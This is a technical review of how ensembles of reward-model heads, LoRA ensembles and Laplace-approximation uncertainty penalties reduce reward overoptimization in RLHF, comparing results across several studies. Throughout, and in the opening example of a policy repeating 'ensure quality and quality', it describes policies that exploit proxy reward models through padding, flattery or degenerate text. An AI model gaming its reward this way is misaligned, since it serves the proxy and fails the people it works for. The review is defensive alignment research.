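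With an ordinary single-head reward model, the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With three heads, it fell less and was about as high as when using the minimum score from three separate reward models. The three-head model needed one epoch of training. Three separate models failed to prevent overoptimization after one epoch each but succeeded after three. Disagreement alone does not easily explain this, since separate models can differ in more ways than heads on one backbone.

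Ahmed and colleagues describe Gleave and Irving's ensemble as heads on a shared backbone, although its members were full copies. They suggest that their own result was better because AlpacaFarm's questions are more open-ended than summarization. More of the reward model's errors would then come from a lack of knowledge, which disagreement can reveal, and fewer from noisy labels. They did not test this on summaries, and elsewhere they describe most AlpacaFarm questions as having a well-defined correct answer. The two results are also compatible, because disagreement can correlate weakly with error on ordinary pairs while using the minimum score still removes some of the worst errors during PPO.

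The experiment does not show whether three heads would still help with larger models, which can find other exploits. The gold model also belongs to the same family as the proxy, so the two may share errors that the gold score would not reveal.

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) used a larger network, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and five heads. Each training example went to one randomly chosen head, so the heads learned from different data. Each head produced a mean and a standard deviation. The policy's reward was a weighted combination of the lowest score and the score from the head with the smallest standard deviation.

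After 800 steps of PPO, policies trained on roughly equal mixtures of the two scores had about 2% higher average accuracy on standard benchmarks than a policy trained without the minimum. In a separate comparison, training on the minimum alone outperformed training on the maximum on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Training on the mean gave results in between, and its performance tended to decline late in training. These benchmarks mostly cover knowledge, arithmetic and reasoning, so they can detect damage to a model's abilities from PPO but would miss many forms of reward hacking, such as padding or flattery.

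Yan and colleagues also replaced the heads' scores with random numbers. After 200 steps, taking the minimum of the random scores had damaged the policy less than using a single random score, and a constant reward had damaged it least. The minimum of five independent, normally distributed scores has 0.67 times the standard deviation of one score, so it gives PPO a weaker signal. Some of the benefit of a minimum may therefore come from weaker optimization rather than from detecting errors. Plotting gold scores against KL divergence, as Ahmed and colleagues did, helps to separate these effects.

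### Ten heads on a frozen backbone

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) adapted the backbone to preferences before freezing it. They trained all of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, with one reward head on about 50,000 comparisons. They then added nine more heads, froze the backbone and trained all ten heads for half an epoch. Each head takes a vector of width 2,048, so this second stage trained only 20,480 parameters. It took 7 hours, compared with 51 for the first stage.

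Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan measured the heads' disagreement on four parts of RewardBench. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024), which they have since rewritten, gives fuller figures. The scores are on a scale from 1 to 20. The table shows the average variance across heads, first for the score of the preferred answer and then for its lead over the rejected one.

| RewardBench category | Variance of the score | Variance of the lead | Median variance of the lead |
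|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 1.38 |
| Difficult chat | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Much of the heads' disagreement about individual scores does not affect which answer scores higher. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so each head can add its own constant to every score, and the constant cancels in the difference. On reasoning pairs, almost no disagreement remains after this cancellation, and the ten heads behave almost like a single head.

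To use the heads in training, Banerjee and colleagues multiplied the KL penalty on each answer by the variance σ² of its ten scores. In the idealized version of this method, the best policy is

π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/(βσ²(x, y)))

where r is the mean score. Suppose that β = 1, one answer scores 2 with a variance of 4, and another scores 1 with a variance of 0.5. The ordinary formula multiplies the first answer's probability by 2.7 relative to the second. With the variance included, the exponents are 0.5 and 2, so the second answer gains by a factor of 4.5 instead.

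The experiment used 80 GPT-2 policies trained with this method and 80 trained with ordinary PPO on the mean score. β was chosen so that both groups stayed at a similar distance from the starting policy. A separate 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold model.

| | Ordinary PPO | PPO with variance |
|---|---|---|
| Average gold score | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Variance of the gold score between policies | 0.076 | 0.012 |
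| Policies worse than the starting policy | 29% | 5% |

The difference in average gold score was not statistically significant, so the method mainly made the results more consistent. If the gold scores were normally distributed, the narrower spread alone would have lowered the share of failures from 29% to about 8%. The method made both bad policies and unusually good ones rarer.

All 160 runs used the same ten heads, so the spread between policies came from randomness in PPO, although the theory behind the method concerns errors that vary between reward models. The answers had at most 32 tokens and training lasted 192 steps, so the policies had little room to exploit padding or overoptimize heavily.

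### Dividing by the variance or subtracting it

The rewritten paper's experiments address some of these problems. Banerjee and colleagues trained twenty heads together with their backbone, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, on about 9,200 human comparisons from AlpacaFarm. The heads averaged only 58.6% accuracy on held-out pairs. In each PPO run, one head supplied the reward and the other nineteen supplied the variance. Repeating the training with different heads as the reward shows how much the outcome depends on a particular head's errors. The policies trained for 3,000 steps and wrote answers of up to 256 tokens.

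Banerjee and colleagues compared the plain score r with two corrections. The first, r − 0.1σ², follows Coste and colleagues. The second is

(r − c) / σ²

where c is a weighted average of the scores in the batch, with less weight on uncertain ones. The table shows how often the trained policy was no better than the starting policy under AlpacaFarm's human-preference reward model, which served as the gold model. The columns give the maximum KL divergence.

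| Policy | Score used by PPO | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | Plain | 15.5% | 20.2% | 37.8% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | Variance subtracted | 15.7% | 20.3% | 37.2% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | Divided by variance | 14.8% | 18.7% | 24.7% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Plain | 27.7% | 47.2% | 64.3% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Variance subtracted | 26.7% | 46.2% | 62.3% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Divided by variance | 7.0% | 5.8% | 4.7% |

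Subtracting the variance made almost no difference. Dividing by it helped more as the policy moved further away, and nearly eliminated failures with the Qwen policy. Subtracting a larger multiple of the variance might not have helped. In simulations with 50 possible answers, raising the coefficient on the subtracted variance from 0.1 to 1 increased the failure rate from 17% to 29%, compared with 16% for the plain score.

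Of the two corrections, subtraction lowers every uncertain score, including those of good answers, while division moves uncertain scores toward the average, lowering high ones and raising low ones. In the simulations, the errors average zero for every answer, so an uncertain answer is as likely to be underrated as overrated, and subtraction penalizes it without reason. Banerjee and colleagues proved that when errors average zero and the policy changes only slightly, weighting by the variance minimizes the chance that the policy ends up worse than it started. The proof does not cover an error that all the heads share.

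The Qwen result is the strongest evidence in this group that disagreement between heads can protect a policy, but it has limitations. The paper counts any improvement over the starting policy as a success, however small, so a low failure rate does not imply a high gold score. It also reports conflicting numbers of Qwen runs, about 20 in the text and 60 to 69 in a table. The baseline is a single head. Without a comparison with the mean or minimum of all twenty heads, we cannot tell how much of the gain depends on dividing by the variance.

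### The number of heads

Ahmed and colleagues suggest that about three heads may be best, because more could add noise instead of useful diversity. They used three in their PPO runs partly because Coste and colleagues had found no gain from four or five separate models. The case for more heads depends on how their scores are combined. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean with three heads, 1.54 with ten and 1.87 with twenty, so going from three heads to twenty little more than doubles the deduction for disagreement.

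A method that uses the variance needs more heads, because a few scores give a poor estimate of it. If the scores are normally distributed, the estimate from m heads has a relative standard error of

√(2 / (m − 1))

This is 100% for three heads, 71% for five, 47% for ten and 32% for twenty. In another simulation by Banerjee and colleagues, ignoring the variance gave a failure rate of 3.4%. Dividing by a variance estimated from three members raised it to 5.2%, while using five members lowered it to 2.3% and using twenty lowered it to 1.0%. With the exact variance, it was 0.8%.

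They also repeated the Qwen experiment with smaller ensembles. At a KL divergence of up to 8, dividing by the variance failed in 14.5% of cases with five heads, 10.7% with ten and 4.7% with twenty. But the plain score's failure rate also fell, from 74.0% with five heads to 64.3% with twenty, although that method uses only one head at a time. Something other than the variance estimate must therefore have changed between the ensembles. Compared with the plain score, dividing by the variance reduced failures by 80% with five heads and by 93% with twenty, so the larger ensemble still did better.

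### When heads differ enough to be useful

Differences between heads can be large without being useful. Suppose three heads rank answers slightly differently, but their constants are 0, 3 and 6. The minimum then nearly always comes from the first head, and the ensemble works like a single reward model. The formula of Ahmed and colleagues takes the minimum of the raw scores, so it is open to this problem. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of measuring a reward model's uncertainty, adds two penalties to each head's loss to keep disagreement meaningful:

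(λ/d) · ‖wᵢ − wᵢ⁰‖² + γ · average of (rᵢ(x, y⁺) + rᵢ(x, y⁻))²

Here wᵢ⁰ holds the head's d random starting weights. The first penalty keeps each head near its own starting point, so the heads do not all converge to the same weights. The second penalty keeps the scores centred on zero, which removes the constants.

As with LoRA members, random starting weights can make the heads disagree most about unfamiliar answers. This probably explains part of the disagreement in the Gemma ensemble. At its learning rate, 2,060 steps could change each weight by only about 0.01, which is roughly the size of the usual random starting values for a layer of that width.

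A Bayesian linear head achieves something similar without an ensemble. It treats the weights as uncertain and calculates the standard deviation of the score directly:

u(x, y) = √(hᵀ H⁻¹ h), where H = λI + the sum of Δh Δhᵀ over the training pairs

Δh is the difference between the final vectors of the two answers in a pair, and I is the identity matrix. Along a direction that never varies in the training data, the variance of the weight is 1/λ. Along a direction where the squared differences add up to 10,000, it is 1/(10,000 + λ). The variance can be small even when the weight is wrong. For example, if raters consistently preferred longer answers and length varies often in the data, the head wrongly rewards length with low variance.

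In *RewardUQ*'s comparisons, the Bayesian head scored highest in most settings on a measure that rewards confident correct choices and penalizes confident mistakes. With frozen general-purpose Qwen 3 backbones, both it and an ensemble of small nonlinear heads did worse than LoRA ensembles. Both improved greatly with frozen Qwen 3 backbones that already had reward-model training on about 26 million comparisons. Freezing therefore seems workable after the backbone has learned to judge answers, as in the Gemma experiment, but less so before. *RewardUQ* did not optimize policies against any of these models.

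Even with a good backbone and centred scores, taking the minimum corrects an undeserved lead only if the heads disagree more about the overrated answer than about an accurately scored one, and by enough to outweigh the error. With three heads, the minimum lowers a score by about 0.85 standard deviations. To overcome an undeserved lead of 2 points, the standard deviation for the overrated answer must be about 2.4 points larger. In the Gemma ensemble, the median variance of the lead corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on chat pairs and 0.1 on reasoning pairs. Disagreement may be greater on the answers that PPO produces than on these ordinary test pairs. If it stays at the level seen on reasoning pairs, extra heads will change almost nothing.

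## Optimization against LoRA ensembles and Bayesian LoRA

Members of a LoRA ensemble can disagree in more ways than heads on a shared backbone, because each member computes its own features. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) proposed these ensembles for language models in general and found consistent gains in accuracy and uncertainty estimates. Three later studies used LoRA reward models to select answers or train policies. Their conclusions conflict on whether averaging the members is enough and on how much the members differ.

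### Three members under best-of-n and PPO

Zhang and colleagues compared ensembles of three separate reward models, three heads on one backbone, and three LoRA adapters. The policy and the reward models started from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama model, which could follow instructions but had no preference training. They used the mean of the three scores for best-of-n with n = 50, 100 and 200, and for PPO with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.02). They ran the best-of-n experiments with ten random seeds and PPO with five. GPT-4 compared the answers with those of a GPT-3 baseline on AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions.

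All the ensembles had higher win rates than a single reward model. Under best-of-n, the separate models and the LoRA members did best, and under PPO the LoRA members did. The policies after the most PPO training also answered the two-turn questions of MT-Bench, with the following scores out of 10:

| Ensemble | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 4.70 ± 0.12 | 3.63 ± 0.22 | 4.16 ± 0.14 |
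| Heads on one backbone | 4.73 ± 0.22 | 3.67 ± 0.19 | 4.20 ± 0.10 |
| LoRA members | 4.86 ± 0.09 | 3.84 ± 0.21 | 4.35 ± 0.12 |

LoRA leads the heads by only 0.15, and if the margins are standard errors, as in the paper's graphs, that difference has a standard error of about 0.16. The first row is puzzling, because Zhang and colleagues write that they could not run PPO with separate models. The table has no row for a single reward model, so the evidence that ensembles beat one model comes from AlpacaEval alone.

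LoRA worked poorly until the whole backbone had learned to predict rewards, so it did not achieve this result by itself. Zhang and colleagues first trained the backbone, with three heads, on machine-generated comparisons with noisy labels. They then froze the backbone and trained a head and a set of LoRA matrices for each ensemble member on human comparisons. The experiment is therefore evidence that LoRA can improve a reward model that already works, but not that it can replace full fine-tuning.

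The two training phases also complicate the comparison. All three members inherit whatever errors the backbone learned in the first phase, and they can disagree about those errors only as far as the second phase changes them. Only the LoRA ensemble had a final phase reserved for human comparisons. An ensemble of heads trained in the same two phases would show how much of the advantage comes from LoRA, but the study did not include this control.

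Zhang and colleagues also tried a pessimistic score, the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. For several multiples, the results did not differ significantly from those with the mean, possibly because a penalty has no effect when the members disagree about equally on all answers to a prompt, since it lowers every score by the same amount. Three members also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. The optimization may also have been too weak for the mean to fail, at least under best-of-n, where n = 200 corresponds to only about 4.3 nats.

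### How alike LoRA members become

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that standard LoRA ensembles gave unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates, and suspected the members were too similar. In standard LoRA, the matrix B starts at zero, so all members begin as the same model. They then train on the same comparisons and change only slightly.

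Uncertainty was measured as the standard deviation of five ensemble members' scores and tracked during policy optimization. With plain LoRA members, it rose rapidly over the first 50 nats of KL divergence, where gold scores could still be high. It therefore did little to distinguish good answers from those of overoptimized policies at roughly 50 to 100 nats.

To push the members apart, Zhai and colleagues added a diversity term to the loss. For each weight matrix that LoRA modifies, they stack the members' A matrices on top of each other. Five members of rank 8 give a matrix of 40 rows. If all the members are identical, only 8 of these rows can be linearly independent, so a higher rank of the stacked matrix means more diversity. The rank is a whole number and hard to optimize, so they use the nuclear norm instead, which is the sum of the singular values. With r̄ for the mean score of the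 members, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r̄(x, y⁺) − r̄(x, y⁻)) − λ · average of ‖A‖\* / ‖A‖F

where ‖A‖\* is the nuclear norm of a stacked matrix and ‖A‖F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by ‖A‖F prevents training from raising the term simply by making all the entries larger. For two members with one row each, both of the same length, the ratio is 1 if the rows are parallel, 1.37 if they meet at 60 degrees and 1.41 if they are perpendicular.

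This measure has two weaknesses. First, it can stop members from becoming alike during training but can hardly make them more diverse than they were at the start. The A matrices start from random values, and random rows with 4,096 entries are already nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.016. 40 such rows reach more than 99% of the largest possible ratio. Second, the measure does not constrain B, although the change to the network is the product BA. Two members may pick up different features that usually occur together, such as length and the number of headings, and still give nearly the same scores.

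The first part of the loss depends only on the mean score. A pair on which two members' score differences are +3 and −1 gives the same value as a pair on which both are +1. Members can therefore disagree about familiar answers without increasing this part of the loss, so their disagreement is a less specific sign that an answer is unfamiliar.

Zhai and colleagues trained reward models on two tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used an OPT model with 350 million parameters and labels from a gold model. For conversations with an assistant, they used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and human labels. Each ensemble had five members.

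| Backbone | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Full fine-tuning, one model | 69.4% | 0.485 |
| OPT | Plain LoRA ensemble | 69.7% | 0.480 |
| OPT | Diverse LoRA ensemble | 69.7% | 0.481 |
| Llama 2 | Full fine-tuning, one model | 68.5% | 0.515 |
| Llama 2 | Plain LoRA ensemble | 71.0% | 0.496 |
| Llama 2 | Diverse LoRA ensemble | 72.0% | 0.485 |

With Llama 2, the plain LoRA ensemble improved on full fine-tuning by 2.5 points, and the diversity term added one more. A comparison with a fully fine-tuned ensemble or a single LoRA model would be needed to tell whether the 2.5 points come from LoRA or from having five members. With OPT, the differences are negligible.

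The calibration errors are hard to interpret. A model that was always 50% confident and ranked 70% of pairs correctly would have an error of only 0.20. In *RewardUQ*, the error typically stayed below 0.10 for LoRA ensembles and the other methods. Zhai and colleagues rescaled each model's score differences to make the largest in the test set correspond to 99% confidence, so their figures depend heavily on a single pair.

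Their LoRA ensembles worked without first training the whole backbone to predict rewards, unlike those of Zhang and colleagues. *RewardUQ* also trained LoRA ensembles directly on general-purpose Qwen 3 models, with eight members of rank 16. The best learning rate in its search was 0.0001, twice the rate Zhang and colleagues list for LoRA. As in Alderete and colleagues' experiments on prompt classification, a poorly chosen learning rate may explain part of LoRA's apparent weakness.

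LoRA ensembles can also be diverse. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) trained 16 members on HAM10000, a dataset of skin lesion images, and found their predictions much more diverse than those of 16 separately trained networks. The separate networks stayed closer to their shared pretrained weights, whereas the LoRA members added strong new directions that were nearly perpendicular across members. Both A and B started from random values in these LoRA members, so the members differed before training. Zhai and colleagues started B at zero, which may partly explain why their members were more alike.

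*POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) keeps LoRA members diverse in another way, using an ensemble of policies rather than reward models. Its LoRA matrices initially leave the output layer unchanged. During training, each member gives each example a random whole-number weight from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. Each member therefore ignores about 37% of the examples, and any two members have only about 40% of the examples in common. The LoRA matrices also learn 10 to 100 times as fast as the shared network.

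The ensemble members' output distributions quickly moved apart and converged again once the members had found the best solution. Menet and colleagues chose a learning rate that brought diversity to a high peak early and then let it decline slowly. They could recognize such a rate after 5% of the training. On a molecular design task, the members' disagreement was almost perfectly correlated with their squared error.

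Both techniques are easy to apply to LoRA reward models but may work less well there. *POETS* keeps collecting new rewards for the answers its members produce, while a reward model usually has a fixed set of comparisons. Gleave and Irving trained each of their reward models on a random half of the data, and disagreement between the models still tracked error only weakly. Random weights also don't remove a bias that is present throughout the data.

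### Averaging the members and penalizing disagreement

Zhai and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty is weak against rare bad answers. Suppose a bad answer's probability has fallen from one in a million under the starting policy π₀ to half that under the current policy π. Then log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] is −0.69, and with β = 0.1, PPO's KL penalty adds 0.07 to the answer's reward. The KL penalty lowers the reward only once the answer is more probable than it was under π₀. A penalty for ensemble disagreement can lower the reward the first time the policy produces the answer.

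Their policy therefore maximizes

r̄(x, y) − β₂ · (u(x, y) − ū)

where u is the standard deviation of the members' scores and ū is its average over the answers seen so far. Subtracting ū doesn't change which answers are better, but it keeps the penalty from lowering all rewards as a group. A separate term penalizes the square of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], which is positive whether an answer has become more or less probable.

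The most informative experiment used the summarization task, with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and a 6-billion-parameter gold model. Zhai and colleagues trained policies with the diverse LoRA ensemble, with and without the uncertainty penalty, using four random seeds. When the policy maximized the ensemble's mean score alone, the gold score still rose and then fell substantially. With the penalty, the gold score no longer declined and ended higher, while disagreement among the ensemble's members stayed moderate.

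Averaging five diverse LoRA members therefore did not prevent overoptimization. This fits the theory that averaging leaves shared errors in place and may not fully cancel an error that only one member makes. It doesn't necessarily contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found the mean and the penalized score equally good. Their best-of-n experiments stopped at a KL divergence of about 4.3 nats, and they report PPO results by training step instead. Zhai and colleagues' policies moved up to about 100 nats from their starting point, far enough for the mean to fail.

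The penalty also lowered the ensemble's own mean score. Zhai and colleagues suggest that it discourages all unfamiliar answers, including good ones. If a penalty mainly keeps the policy closer to its starting point, stopping an unpenalized run at its peak might work nearly as well. In a second comparison, the complete method reached higher gold scores at a smaller KL divergence than ordinary reinforcement learning, so early stopping is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But the ordinary runs used a single, fully fine-tuned reward model, so the two setups differed in the trained parameters, the number of members and the penalty all at once.

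The design of the summarization test also favoured ensembles. The gold model relabelled all the comparisons, so the labels contained no errors by its standard. The reward models' mistakes therefore came from limited data, limited capacity or imperfect training. Disagreement between ensemble members is more likely to reveal such mistakes than to reveal a bias that they all learned from the raters.

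In the conversation task, where the reward model learned from human labels, the complete method again did better than ordinary reinforcement learning. However, the gold model had only 3 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for the reward model, so it may miss some exploits that a larger model would detect. Zhai and colleagues chose it because it had been trained on more data.

A later comparison by other researchers was much less favourable. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, trained five LoRA reward models of rank 32 on Llama 7B and penalized their disagreement during PPO. They tried both an ordinary ensemble, whose members differed in their seeds, and the method of Zhai and colleagues, and kept the better result for each dataset. GPT-4 and human raters then compared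 the trained policy's answers with those of a policy trained with the paper's own method, AdvPO, which estimates uncertainty from the reward model's final vector.

| AdvPO's opponent | Dataset | AdvPO won | Tie | AdvPO lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with one reward model | Conversations | 31.0% | 49.0% | 20.0% |
| PPO with penalized LoRA ensemble | Conversations | 65.5% | 15.5% | 19.0% |
| PPO with one reward model | Summaries | 75.0% | 7.0% | 18.0% |
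| PPO with penalized LoRA ensemble | Summaries | 84.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% |

On both datasets, AdvPO beat the LoRA ensemble by a wider margin than it beat ordinary PPO. This suggests that the LoRA ensemble produced a worse policy than a single reward model did, although Zhang, Ton and colleagues did not compare those two policies directly. The cause could be either the penalty or less accurate LoRA reward models. They were also testing a competitor to their own method and may have tuned it less carefully. Even so, their test is the closest thing to an independent replication of Zhai and colleagues' method, and it did not reproduce the benefit.

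### A distribution around one LoRA solution

An ensemble measures uncertainty by training several models. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, instead trained one LoRA reward model and estimated how much its weights could change while still fitting the data about as well. If such changes would greatly alter an answer's score, the data does little to determine that score. They estimated the range of possible weights with the Laplace approximation, which replaces a complicated probability distribution with a normal distribution around its peak.

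Let θ be the list of all LoRA weights. Before seeing any data, the method assumes that each weight is normally distributed around zero with variance 1/λ. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the probability of θ given the comparisons is, up to a constant,

L(θ) = the sum of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all pairs − (λ/2) · ‖θ‖²

The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry loss with its sign reversed. Ordinary training finds the weights θ̂ at the peak of L, or close to it. The slope at the peak is zero, so near the peak L depends mainly on its curvature:

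L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) − ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂)

where H = F + λI. The matrix F measures how sharply the fit to the data worsens as the weights move away from θ̂. For Bradley-Terry comparisons, the usual approximation is

F = the sum of p(1 − p) · Δg Δgᵀ over all pairs

Here p is the model's predicted probability that the preferred answer wins. The vector g(x, y) is the gradient of an answer's score, or how much the score changes per unit change in each LoRA weight, and Δg is the difference between the gradients of the two answers in a pair. A pair with p = 0.5 has p(1 − p) = 0.25, while a pair predicted with 99% confidence has about 0.01 and adds little.

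Taking the exponential of L gives a normal distribution over the weights with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹. To turn this into uncertainty about a score, the method treats the score as a linear function of the weights near θ̂:

r_θ(x, y) ≈ r_θ̂(x, y) + g(x, y) · (θ − θ̂)

A linear function of normally distributed weights is itself normally distributed. Its mean is the ordinary score, and its variance is

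Λ(x, y) = g(x, y)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x, y)

The Bayesian linear head described earlier is the special case in which only the head's weights are uncertain. The gradient of the score is then the final vector h, and the formula becomes hᵀH⁻¹h. (*RewardUQ* left out the factors p(1 − p) to save computation.)

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues tested two pessimistic scores, each with an adjustable strength k:

r(x, y) − k · √Λ(x, y)

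r(x, y) − k · Λ(x, y)

Suppose a model has two LoRA weights and λ = 1. The training data contains 396 evenly matched pairs whose gradients differ by 1 in the first weight and not at all in the second. The curvature is 396 × 0.25 + 1 = 100 for the first weight and 1 for the second, so their variances are 0.01 and 1.

| Answer | Score | Gradient | Variance | Score − √Λ | Score − Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
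| Familiar | 2.5 | (2, 0) | 0.04 | 2.30 | 2.46 |
| Unfamiliar | 3.0 | (2, 1) | 1.04 | 1.98 | 1.96 |

The unfamiliar answer has the higher score, but part of that score depends on a weight that the data does not constrain. With k = 1, either penalty gives the familiar answer the higher score.

Calculating H exactly is impossible for a model of realistic size. The rank-8 LoRA from the earlier size comparison has 4.2 million weights, so its H would have about 18 trillion entries. The method instead uses a Kronecker-factored approximation, which builds the curvature for each weight matrix from two smaller matrices (*Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, 2026). The method needs no further training, but scoring each answer requires a gradient as well as the usual forward pass.

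The variance covers only uncertainty about weights near θ̂, so it leaves out distant solutions that fit the data equally well. Like the Bayesian head, the method also misses any bias that the data consistently supports.

### Best-of-n with the Laplace penalty

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues ran the proxy-and-gold experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Their proxy was a 70-million-parameter Pythia model trained with rank-8 LoRA. The gold model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama reward model trained on human preferences from AlpacaFarm, also labelled the proxy's training pairs. The policy generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

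The same 12,500 answers supply results for every smaller n. Ordering the N answers to a prompt by proxy score from lowest to highest, the expected gold score for best-of-n is the weighted sum of all the gold scores, where the answer at position i has the weight

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The numerator counts the groups of n answers in which answer i has the highest score, because the other n − 1 must come from the i − 1 answers below it. For N = 4 and n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. With N = 12,500, the top answer's weight is 0.8% at n = 100 and 100% at n = 12,500. The estimates at the highest optimization pressure, where overoptimization matters most, therefore depend on one answer per prompt.

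Without a penalty, the gold score began to fall at high KL divergence. The Laplace penalty improved the gold score considerably. The gap between penalized and unpenalized proxy scores grew with n, so the answers with inflated proxy scores were increasingly those with high uncertainty. The two penalties performed similarly across the tested strengths of k = 1, 3, 5 and 10, with perhaps a slight advantage for the variance penalty at lower KL.

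At still higher strengths, up to k = 30, quality fell more with the standard-deviation penalty than with the variance penalty. This may only reflect the scale of the scores. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the variance is 0.04, so at k = 10 the standard-deviation penalty subtracts 2 points and the variance penalty only 0.4.

They also trained several LoRA proxies with different starting weights and data orders. The mean of these proxies performed much better than a single proxy, and adding the Laplace penalty improved it further. If the members' errors are independent, the variance of the mean score is

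(Λ₁ + Λ₂ + … + Λₘ) / m²

For five members with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, this formula understates the true variance by a factor of 4.2.

This combined penalty also leaves out disagreement between the members' ordinary scores. In the earlier example of three members, a bad answer scored 5.0, 1.0 and 0.6, and its mean of 2.2 beat the honest answer's 2.0. Suppose every member's Laplace variance is 0.04 for both answers. With k = 1, the standard-deviation penalty lowers both means by 0.12, so the bad answer stays ahead. Subtracting the members' disagreement would have put it far behind. A penalty that adds both kinds of uncertainty might do better than either alone, but Yang, Robeyns and colleagues did not test one.

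Their paper opens with a case of severe overoptimization under reinforcement learning. Asked for an example of a company that gives back to its community, the policy repeated phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The proxy scored this answer 7.1, while the gold model scored it −0.9. The conclusion mentions that the Laplace penalty also helps in reinforcement learning, but the reported experiments use only best-of-n. This is a milder test than the training that led to the repetitive answer, because best-of-n can select only answers that the starting policy already produces.

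### What varied between the experiments

| | Zhang and colleagues | Zhai and colleagues | Yang, Robeyns and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 7 billion | 350 million and 7 billion | 70 million |
| Policy | 7 billion | 1.3 billion and 7 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Alternative to LoRA | Separate models; heads on one backbone | One fully fine-tuned model | None |
| LoRA members | 3 | 5 | 1 or several |
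| Optimization | Best-of-n up to 200; PPO | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-n up to 12,500 |
| Effect of the penalty | No significant difference | Removed overoptimization | Reduced overoptimization |
| Judge | GPT-4 | Gold models of 6 and 3 billion | Gold model of 7 billion |

Only Zhang and colleagues compared a LoRA ensemble with other kinds of ensemble, but they trained it on a different schedule. Zhai and colleagues isolated the effect of the penalty but did not report results for plain LoRA members with the same penalty, so the diversity term's effect on the gold score is unknown. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues used LoRA for every proxy in their experiment, so their results concern the Laplace penalty and averaging, and do not show whether LoRA is more or less robust than full fine-tuning.

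The two clearest benefits of a penalty also came from the smallest reward models, with 70 and 350 million parameters. Small models make more mistakes on unfamiliar answers, which leaves more for a penalty to correct. Larger models may make fewer such mistakes but be more overconfident when they do. *RewardUQ*, which tested LoRA ensembles on models with up to 4 billion parameters, found that its combined measure of accuracy and confidence improved more slowly as models grew, and attributes this to overconfidence in larger models. No method was best throughout, and the size and initial training of the backbone mattered more than the choice between LoRA, heads and a Bayesian head.

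No published study seems to have repeated the policy experiments with diverse LoRA ensembles or Laplace-LoRA on reward models much larger than 7 billion parameters. Newer work has mostly used other methods. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the Laplace approximation only to a head of about 512 parameters, and uses the uncertainty to choose which answers people should compare next. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) train a reward model to estimate a preference and its confidence from examples placed in the input. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reports less reward hacking on three preference datasets under GRPO, a newer relative of PPO that scores each answer against others for the same prompt. That result supports using uncertainty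 during training, but it doesn't test whether LoRA ensembles or a Laplace approximation provide the right kind of uncertainty.

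## Comparisons with full-size ensembles and other defences

Ensembles of heads or LoRA adapters are less compute-intensive versions of an older defence, the ensemble of complete reward models. Full-size ensembles are therefore a natural standard for judging them. An exploit that works on every member of a full-size ensemble will probably also work on members that share a backbone.

### Five complete reward models

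Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions. For some runs, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models of the same size, which was 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. All five started from the same pretrained network and trained on the same data, and differed only in the random starting weights of the reward head and the order of the training examples.

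The researchers combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance. With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-12,500 sampling, all three methods raised the final gold score above a single reward model's, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Of the three, only the mean still led to overoptimization with noisy labels.

PPO was a harder test than the previous setting. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 prevented overoptimization without a noticeable loss of quality. A single reward model required β = 0.2, which substantially lowered the final gold score. The ensembles' gold scores remained stable in a longer run of 10,000 steps.

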